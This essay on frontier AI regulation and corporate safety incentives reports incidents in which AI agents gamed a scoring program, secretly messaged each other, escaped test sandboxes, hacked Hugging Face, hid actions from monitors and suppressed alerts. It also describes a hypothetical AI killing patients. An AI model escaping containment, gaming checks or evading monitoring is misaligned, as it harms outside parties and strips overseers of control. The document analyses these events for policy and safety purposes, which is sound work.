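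Illinois then borrowed from both states' laws and restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). MeriTalk reports that the House had passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. These votes suggest that audits were not too controversial to pass, at least in Illinois.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and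 a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

These are good conditions for an audit, but the auditor only checks whether the developer has complied with the act. In practice, this mostly means checking that the developer has written a safety framework, followed it and published the required reports. The developer sets its own thresholds for danger, and may change them if it publishes the new version with a justification, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Since a company can also be fined for breaking its framework, it has some reason to promise less.

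From January 2027, one clause of the act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement has to give only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the act gives the state no ground for rejecting it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

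SB 1047 would have started audits in January 2026, so if Illinois keeps to its timetable, the veto will have delayed compulsory audits by two years. But Illinois's audits would still start two years before the ones California deleted from SB 53, which would have begun in 2030. That is a point in favour of letting several states try.

### Registering auditors before requiring audits

California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from January 2029 only those on it may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

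Neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire an outside organisation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers can operate in California without using a designated organisation or undergoing an audit. They have a modest incentive to be audited, because a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive texts, shows that under the first version, private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, but both ideas were eventually dropped. The presumption would have protected developers against claims from people injured by their products, so removing it was not simply a concession to industry. However, removing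 it also took away the main reason for developers to volunteer for certification.

AB 1405 was also scaled back. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the deadline for the register moved from January 2027 to January 2029. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are auditing it.

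Illinois will require audits a year before California has to register auditors, and California's SB 53 still doesn't require any audits. Someone planning a roadmap would be unlikely to choose this order. A follower of Lindblom would answer that a later California legislature will find it easier to require audits once there are qualified people to do them.

### The European Union and China

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Member states added some in December 2022, and the European Parliament wrote stronger ones in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made these models famous. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation. The compromise kept binding rules but reserved the strictest ones for models with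 "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. The Commission had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after its first proposal. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Under Article 93 of the act, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. No American state has a comparable power. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it would normally use this power only when people were already using it.

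The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, a fine of three per cent of turnover is $15 million, five times the highest fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, and the gap widens as the company grows.

China has moved faster because its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can issue rules without going through a legislature. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and created a register of algorithms. The generative AI rules followed in August 2023, only four months after the first draft. They reused the register and required a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion. If a provider refuses to correct a serious violation, the regulator can order it to suspend the service.

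The regulator has since made rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) describes two large companies preparing to switch features off before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The regulator is applying the branch method quickly, with each set of rules adding to the last.

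It is less clear how much these rules protect against the dangers discussed in the frontier debate. The assessments deal mainly with content, including political content. The 2023 draft would have made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final text calls for effective measures to improve it. More importantly, the final text exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a developer could lose control of a model in its own laboratory without breaking these rules.

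### Reversals

Some steps did not last. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

The federal order still shapes state law after its repeal, however. California and Illinois both put its threshold of 10^26 into their statutes. Legislators needed a definition of a frontier model and took the one that officials and companies had already worked with, as Lindblom would have expected.

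Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, which is not much more than California already required. The Trump administration wants one federal AI law in place of separate state laws, and in February 2026 the White House sent a letter opposing the bill. Despite its modest requirements, the bill failed in a legislature controlled by the president's party.

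In Europe, the reversal was a delay. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had asked for the delay partly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready, which is the kind of problem a roadmap is supposed to prevent. The duties on frontier models were not postponed.

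### Transparency, audits and the power to stop a model

Incremental policy has done best on transparency. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York will impose similar requirements in 2027. Illinois will require the reports on new models from 2027 and the safety frameworks from 2028.

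The public will learn much less about incidents. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2029. The state offices that read the reports will need money. California's legislature estimated that the state's Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year from the general fund. New York and Illinois charge the developers instead, which should make the work less vulnerable to budget cuts.

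Independent audit is at an earlier stage. Among the American laws in the table, only the Illinois law requires an audit, and that requirement won't start until 2028. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, but this is an inspection power rather than a regular audit of every large developer.

American states have made no progress toward giving public authorities the power to stop a model. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would each have made some releases illegal, but both provisions failed. The federal government temporarily took Anthropic's Fable off the market in June 2026, but only by using export controls written for other purposes. The EU has had a standing power to stop models since August 2026, and China has had one over services offered to the public for longer.

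These subgoals advanced in order of their burden on developers, lightest first. Publishing a framework takes little work for a company that already has one, an audit is more expensive, and a blocked release could make a company fall behind its competitors.

### Whether these laws needed an accident

Almost all of these measures began before any notable accident with a frontier model. The EU and China published their first proposals in 2021, SB 1047 followed in February 2024, and California and New York introduced their other bills in early 2025. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* dates the Illinois bill to January 2025, but under the title "Business-Tech", so it is unclear when legislators inserted the AI text. The bill had passed both chambers by the end of May 2026, before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in.

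European legislators had examples of harm from simpler systems. For example, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, based partly on an automated risk score. If that counts as an AI accident, the AI Act came after one. But the Act also regulates general-purpose models, which had nothing to do with that scandal.

These dates show that governments do pass some rules without an accident. The American record also supports fairly well the narrower claim that such early rules place little burden on developers. The provision that would have constrained developers most, a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, never took effect in California or New York. Newsom vetoed the California bill that contained it, and New York's legislators dropped it when they rewrote the act that Hochul had signed on condition of changes.

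Europe and China fit the narrower claim badly, because both acted without a disaster forcing them to. The EU gave the Commission power to have a model withdrawn, backed by large fines. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's sudden fame drew legislators' attention to general-purpose models, as an accident might have. China's leaders acted early because they wanted control over what the public sees from chatbots.

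The American evidence also lacks a comparison, because it shows that strong provisions failed before an accident but not whether they would have passed after one. The two California bills on auditors offer a first, weak test. The Senate approved SB 813 by 37 votes to 0 in its final vote on 30 August 2026, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public. FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* shows that an earlier version had passed the same chamber by 31 to 7 in January. The break-in may have won over some of the opponents, but the bill had also become weaker since January and still didn't require any developer to have an audit.

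## Why AI companies may wait for an accident before they act

The AI laws that American states have passed so far mostly require developers to publish what they already do. Most precautions against an accident with a frontier model are therefore still voluntary, and on the accident-driven view, developers will take too few until something has gone wrong. A simple economic calculation gives a reason to expect this. Since July 2026 there has also been a real accident, and companies did enough before and after it to test the calculation.

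### When a precaution pays

A company that cares only about its own profits will buy a precaution when

cost < fall in the probability of an accident × harm × share of the harm that the company bears.

From society's point of view, an AI company should buy a safety measure whenever it costs less than the resulting fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by the total harm the accident would cause. That total includes harm to people outside the company.

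Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of harm, mostly outside the company, and better monitoring would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. The monitoring would be worth $500 million a year to society. If the company expects to bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems, the monitoring is worth $50 million a year to the company, so it would not pay $200 million a year for it.

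After an accident, the company thinks that the yearly risk is 10% and that monitoring would cut it to 5%. It also expects courts and customers to be less forgiving, so it raises its estimate of its own share of the harm to 30%. The monitoring is now worth $750 million to the company, so it pays the $200 million. These figures are invented, but the company's initial refusal and later change of mind don't depend on the exact numbers.

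The company would buy the monitoring mainly because of its new estimate of the risk. If it still expected to bear only 10% of the harm, a fall in risk from 10% to 5% would be worth $250 million, more than the monitoring costs. If it expected to bear 30% but still believed the old estimate, the monitoring would be worth only $150 million, which is less than it costs. Heavier liability could be enough without a new estimate. At the old estimate, the company would buy the monitoring once it expected to bear more than 40% of the harm, and a legislature could impose a share that large before any accident.

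Raising an estimate of yearly risk from 2% to 10% after a single accident can be sound reasoning rather than panic. Suppose managers think there is a 95% chance that the yearly risk is 1% and a 5% chance that it is 21%. Their average estimate is 2%. An accident is 21 times as likely if the risk is high, so after one accident Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the chance of high risk to just over half. The average estimate becomes 11.5%. A year without an accident lowers it only to about 1.8%. So a company that acts after an accident need not have been lying or stupid beforehand. It may have been honestly unsure until the accident, which mostly harmed other people, gave it better evidence.

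### What competitors add to the price

A precaution can also take time, and in a race the delay may matter more than the money. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one. Everyone gets 0 from a disaster, and the winner gets 1 from a safe win. The losers of a safe race get 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

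When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can keep its lead only if its safety level is at most d/e, where d is the size of its lead and e is how bad the teams think losing is compared with a disaster. If the leader were any safer, the team behind could gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, if the teams think losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If they mind losing half as much, the leader chooses 0.4. If e is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be perfectly safe.

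Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding competing teams can make a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that information can also raise the risk, because teams that know how close their rivals are have more reason to neglect safety.

The teams in this model already know the odds of a disaster, so an accident would teach them nothing about those odds. It could make them safer only by reducing enmity between them or increasing the lead. Real developers don't know the odds, so an accident could change their behaviour more. The model also assumes that safety only slows developers down. In practice an accident can slow them down too, as when OpenAI had to stop training to secure its systems.

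### Companies that cannot pay, and warnings that become routine

A company can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzes how this limit weakens the incentive to prevent harm. A company with $10 billion in assets can pay for at most 20% of a $50 billion harm. Even if the law made it fully liable, the monitoring in the example would be worth only $100 million to the company before the accident, half of what it costs.

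The gap widens as the harm grows. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, roughly Stuart Russell's figure for Chernobyl, the monitoring would be worth $10 billion a year to society but still only $100 million to the company. Liability is therefore weakest against the accidents people fear most. After a small accident, a company can become convinced that courts will be strict, but it still couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Safety rules set in advance don't have this weakness if a regulator can check compliance before an accident. Compulsory insurance might also help, if any insurer would cover such a loss.

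The calculation also assumes that managers raise their estimate of the risk when they see something alarming. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA did the reverse. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, so flights continued. Each safe return made the damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers were following the rules, by standards they had gradually come to accept, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule.

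An organisation like this counts a near miss as one more year without an accident. In the example, its estimate falls from 2% to 1.8% when it should probably have risen.

### What companies did before July 2026

The leading developers were prepared on paper. OpenAI's published *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how staff detect, investigate and report critical safety incidents. OpenAI also sometimes applied its rules before it was sure that it had to. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026, according to the system cards it published with them. A High rating calls for extra safeguards, but it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing either product, so the company lost little ground to competitors.

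A promise to stop would have required a much greater sacrifice. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped the pledge in February. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the result of the racing model, in which the size of a team's lead limits how many safety precautions it can take without falling behind.

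Yet Anthropic also took some steps that spring that slowed its own work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month, because staff were producing environments faster than anyone could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty and returned them to use only after they were repaired.

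The same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. According to both Anthropic's post and Gizmodo, this move began in early April, before the summer's incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it alongside the pauses that followed those incidents, which makes it look like a reaction to them. Gizmodo adds that the move began around the time Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of the model's cyberattack abilities.

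Withholding its strongest model can make a developer fall behind, so the claim that companies do nothing serious before an accident is too strong. Anthropic's later research also suggests that the April clean-up was useful. The company trained a model on 80 faulty environments and put it through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment can't show how much harm the clean-up prevented, because it used a high concentration of faulty environments and Anthropic was judging its own work.

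Much of this spending protected Anthropic. Faulty environments produce a worse product, and anyone who steals a model takes the company's most valuable property. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A model that misbehaved there would mostly harm people outside the company. The precaution formula predicts gaps there, though an outsider could not rule out a simple oversight.

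### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and some looked for answers in other companies' systems. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 93% of those the agents discussed.

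METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board from 7 to 13 July. The agents worked out within four hours how to cheat on the exercises, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results. OpenAI reports that its version of the program never ran the check they were trying to get past, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

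The damage was modest for an event that drew so much attention. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. They broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's customers lost nothing, but the agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 12 May, an agent left the first note for other agents. Later that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff removed some exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board, then let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board,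 and within days they had breached Hugging Face.

Restarting the tests before anyone understood what had gone wrong resembles the decisions Vaughan described. The failure in May looks more like what she called structural secrecy, in which divisions within an organisation keep a warning from reaching the people who could act on it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. If so, they were unaware of the risk and never judged it acceptable.

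OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because its researchers have improved their monitors with this incident in mind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

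This is about the closest real case to the $200 million monitoring in the example. The technique existed before the accident, and OpenAI extended it to all such tests of its strongest models only afterwards. But OpenAI says it had considered training runs and internal use riskier than tests. It was already paying for monitoring, and its mistake was partly that it misjudged where the danger was.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real systems. A partner company had built these tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no connection. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body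 that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face break-in.

In July, Anthropic called the three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

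In August Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search, covering 481 million transcripts, turned up nothing else as severe. Nobody knew about the January incident for about seven months, so it changed nobody's behaviour in that time. A company can learn from an accident only if it notices it, so making rules after accidents depends on monitoring, one of the precautions that companies are said to neglect. Even known incidents may have little effect. The Decoder reported in July that METR had recently documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and none of those had led a developer to stop training.

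### The pauses, and what outlived them

After the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. Reinforcement learning, which appears in three rows of the table, is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed with wider monitoring |
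| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Started under the new controls |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Resumed with internet access barred |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Some weeks in August | Resumed by 31 August, with new rules for partners |
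| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

Both pauses were partial. Fortune reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during its August pause. Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause, according to Nolan (2026), but the two companies had no agreement to pause. In its August post, Anthropic distinguished pacing that a company can do alone from pacing that needs an industry-wide agreement, and asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the latter. If either company had stopped for six months, the other could have passed it. Each instead used its pause to make its test environments safer, then resumed the paused work.

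OpenAI's responses to two similar events show how much its approach had changed. In late May, a team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission, but testing continued. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident but still stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from test environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training. The comparison isn't perfect, since by September the models were stronger and federal officials were watching. Even so, OpenAI responded more strongly to a contained near miss than it had to much worse signs four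 months earlier.

The accident was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave for its August pause. The other was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that this was possible, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. That rule worked like a capability trigger, because it was a response to a finding about what the model could do. OpenAI might have paused because of Astra alone, but this can't be tested now.

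OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to classify. Reuters reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI gave up a planned product because of a test result, as a good safety framework should ensure, but it did so two months after the Hugging Face break-in and about a week after the September incident. A year earlier, the same result might have led to a warning in the system card and a release on schedule.

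Most of the measures that lasted let training continue. OpenAI now isolates risky work from the internet and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also revising its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that contains the High and Critical ratings, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has software that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to seal their test environments, monitor each run live, and confirm beforehand that every exercise has a solution. This last check takes little effort and, judging by OpenAI's 198 unsolved exercises, could prevent a good deal of trouble.

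Companies in a race can tolerate a monitoring system that takes 20% extra computing power, but they can't tolerate pausing. This may be why the pauses ended after weeks and the monitoring stayed.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators could reduce the two weaknesses that Vaughan described, because they are less used to a company's habits and can carry a warning past its internal divisions. By the time of the July break-in, METR had already spent much of the previous year reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman went further and promised to embed evaluators in their companies and give them access like an employee's.

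Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give a METR team this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

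OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Four organisations will each examine part of its work. Apollo Research, for example, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

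OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme is worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention the pledge. The restriction on conversations matters most because, in May, the people who had seen the warning were ordinary employees, and an evaluator who could talk only to approved staff might never have met them.

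In an earlier trial, one researcher each from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

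Companies have two reasons to limit what outside evaluators publish. The first is that evaluators might reveal trade secrets. The second follows from the precaution formula, because the more outsiders publish about a failure, the more of its cost the company is likely to bear through lost customers and lawsuits. Publishing makes evaluators more useful to the public, but it also makes companies less willing to work with them, so an arrangement that depends on the company's consent may end after a very damaging finding.

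### Who pays for the break-in

California is now trying to raise OpenAI's share of the cost. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He calls the break-in one of 80 known incidents and "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on these claims.

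How much the suit could cost OpenAI depends on the remedy. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, far too little to influence a frontier developer. A court could also count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to. An order to surrender profits could cost enough to influence every developer.

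The suit came too late to explain the August precautions. By then OpenAI had paused training, extended its monitoring and published its findings. Fear of being sued may have contributed, but so may embarrassment or the discovery that its agents had taken over one of its own clusters.

A successful suit could also give other developers a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents or publish less about them, because Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. These include its report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Anthropic found its January incident only by searching its own records, and nobody outside the company could have made it look. A duty to search for incidents and report them, with a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than for having one, would remove much of the incentive to look away.

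## How an accident turns into a law

OpenAI and Anthropic changed some of their practices after the Hugging Face break-in, but mostly by choice, and they could reverse those changes. A binding rule takes more steps. Someone suffers harm, the public and politicians notice it, and they trace it to a cause. Enough people then demand action, someone has a proposal ready, a legislature passes it, and an agency enforces it. Any of these steps can fail, though people who expect rules to follow a disaster often talk as if the disaster were enough. Political scientists have studied most of the steps.

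### Harm and notice

Public attention does not follow harm very closely. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that a problem is usually at its worst before the public takes an interest in it, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

Thomas Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied how natural disasters and industrial accidents affect this neglect. He found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. His 1997 book *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, the book shows that disasters with more damage and news coverage generally drew more attention to the problems behind them, but the politics that followed differed greatly between fields. Lecture slides on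 the book from MIT OpenCourseWare list three more influences on attention: how widely the disaster was felt, how many groups spoke up about it, and what they thought of existing policy. These factors explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes.

AI developers can miss incidents in their own systems. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own, and an outsider could not have found it at all. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI systems and reporting those signs to policymakers. The framework would help with incidents that are visible to experts but not to the public.

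Public reaction seems to depend more on disruption to daily life than on technical seriousness. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but didn't reach the pipeline's controls. The company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the two attacks. The comparison is imperfect, because American politicians were always likely to care more about a petrol shortage in their own country.

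### Attribution to a cause

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines. It concludes that costs and suffering would fall if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

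Elmore's case is probably too pessimistic about the investigation. If thousands of people died in hospitals that used the same software, investigators would suspect it fairly soon. But she is right that the first explanations tend to stick, and that people can still disagree about what the cause means after it has been proven.

People also have to decide which part of the AI industry to blame. The MIRI researchers expect that if an armed police robot killed a protester, much of the anger would fall on the police and the robot's manufacturer, and little on the company that developed the underlying AI. Interest groups will try to influence this choice. Birkland found that they often work to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. A developer can truthfully describe a break-in as a badly configured test, which leads to a better test environment, while a campaigner can truthfully describe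 it as a sign that nobody controls these systems, which leads to a law.

### Demand for action

Even when the public knows what happened and whom to blame, it may not stay interested for long. Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public is not.
2. The public discovers the problem, often through a dramatic series of events, and believes that the government can solve it quickly.
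3. People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and by then another issue has usually reached its second stage.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before its discovery, and the institutions created to deal with it mostly survive.

Issues that go through this cycle tend to have three features. Most people don't suffer from the problem, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and the problem isn't exciting or no longer is. AI accidents have had the first two features so far. The harm has fallen on a few organisations, while millions of people use the products and a handful of companies earn a great deal from them. Support for a strict rule is therefore most at risk in the third stage. A voter who is angry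 at an AI company in the week of an accident may feel differently after learning that the rule would delay or remove a tool they use at work.

AI may also hold public attention longer than most issues. Downs thought public interest in the environment would fade slowly, partly because people could blame pollution on a small number of rich and powerful companies. People could also blame harm from frontier AI on a few such companies.

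*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments are bad at acting on forecasts of abstract technical risks. After an accident, advocates can instead ask governments to respond to a failure that has already happened, so politicians may become willing to discuss pauses and mandatory oversight. This helps most with rules against a repeat of the same accident, because a rule against something much worse would still rest on a forecast.

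### A ready proposal

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the proposal has to exist before the accident. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, 247 interviews in all, and concluded that three "streams" run largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, officials learn from statistics, complaints and crises that something is wrong.
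- In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and revise them, often for years before any politician wants them.
- In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure groups change what politicians are willing to support.

A policy window opens when the three briefly come together. People who have been waiting with a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then present it as the answer to the current problem. The window may close because politicians feel they have dealt with the matter, because a first attempt failed and they won't spend more effort on it, because the people in office change, or because nobody had a workable proposal. Drafting a complicated law from scratch can easily take longer than the window stays open.

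Kingdon also thought that a crisis seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry that people already had, or follow similar events.

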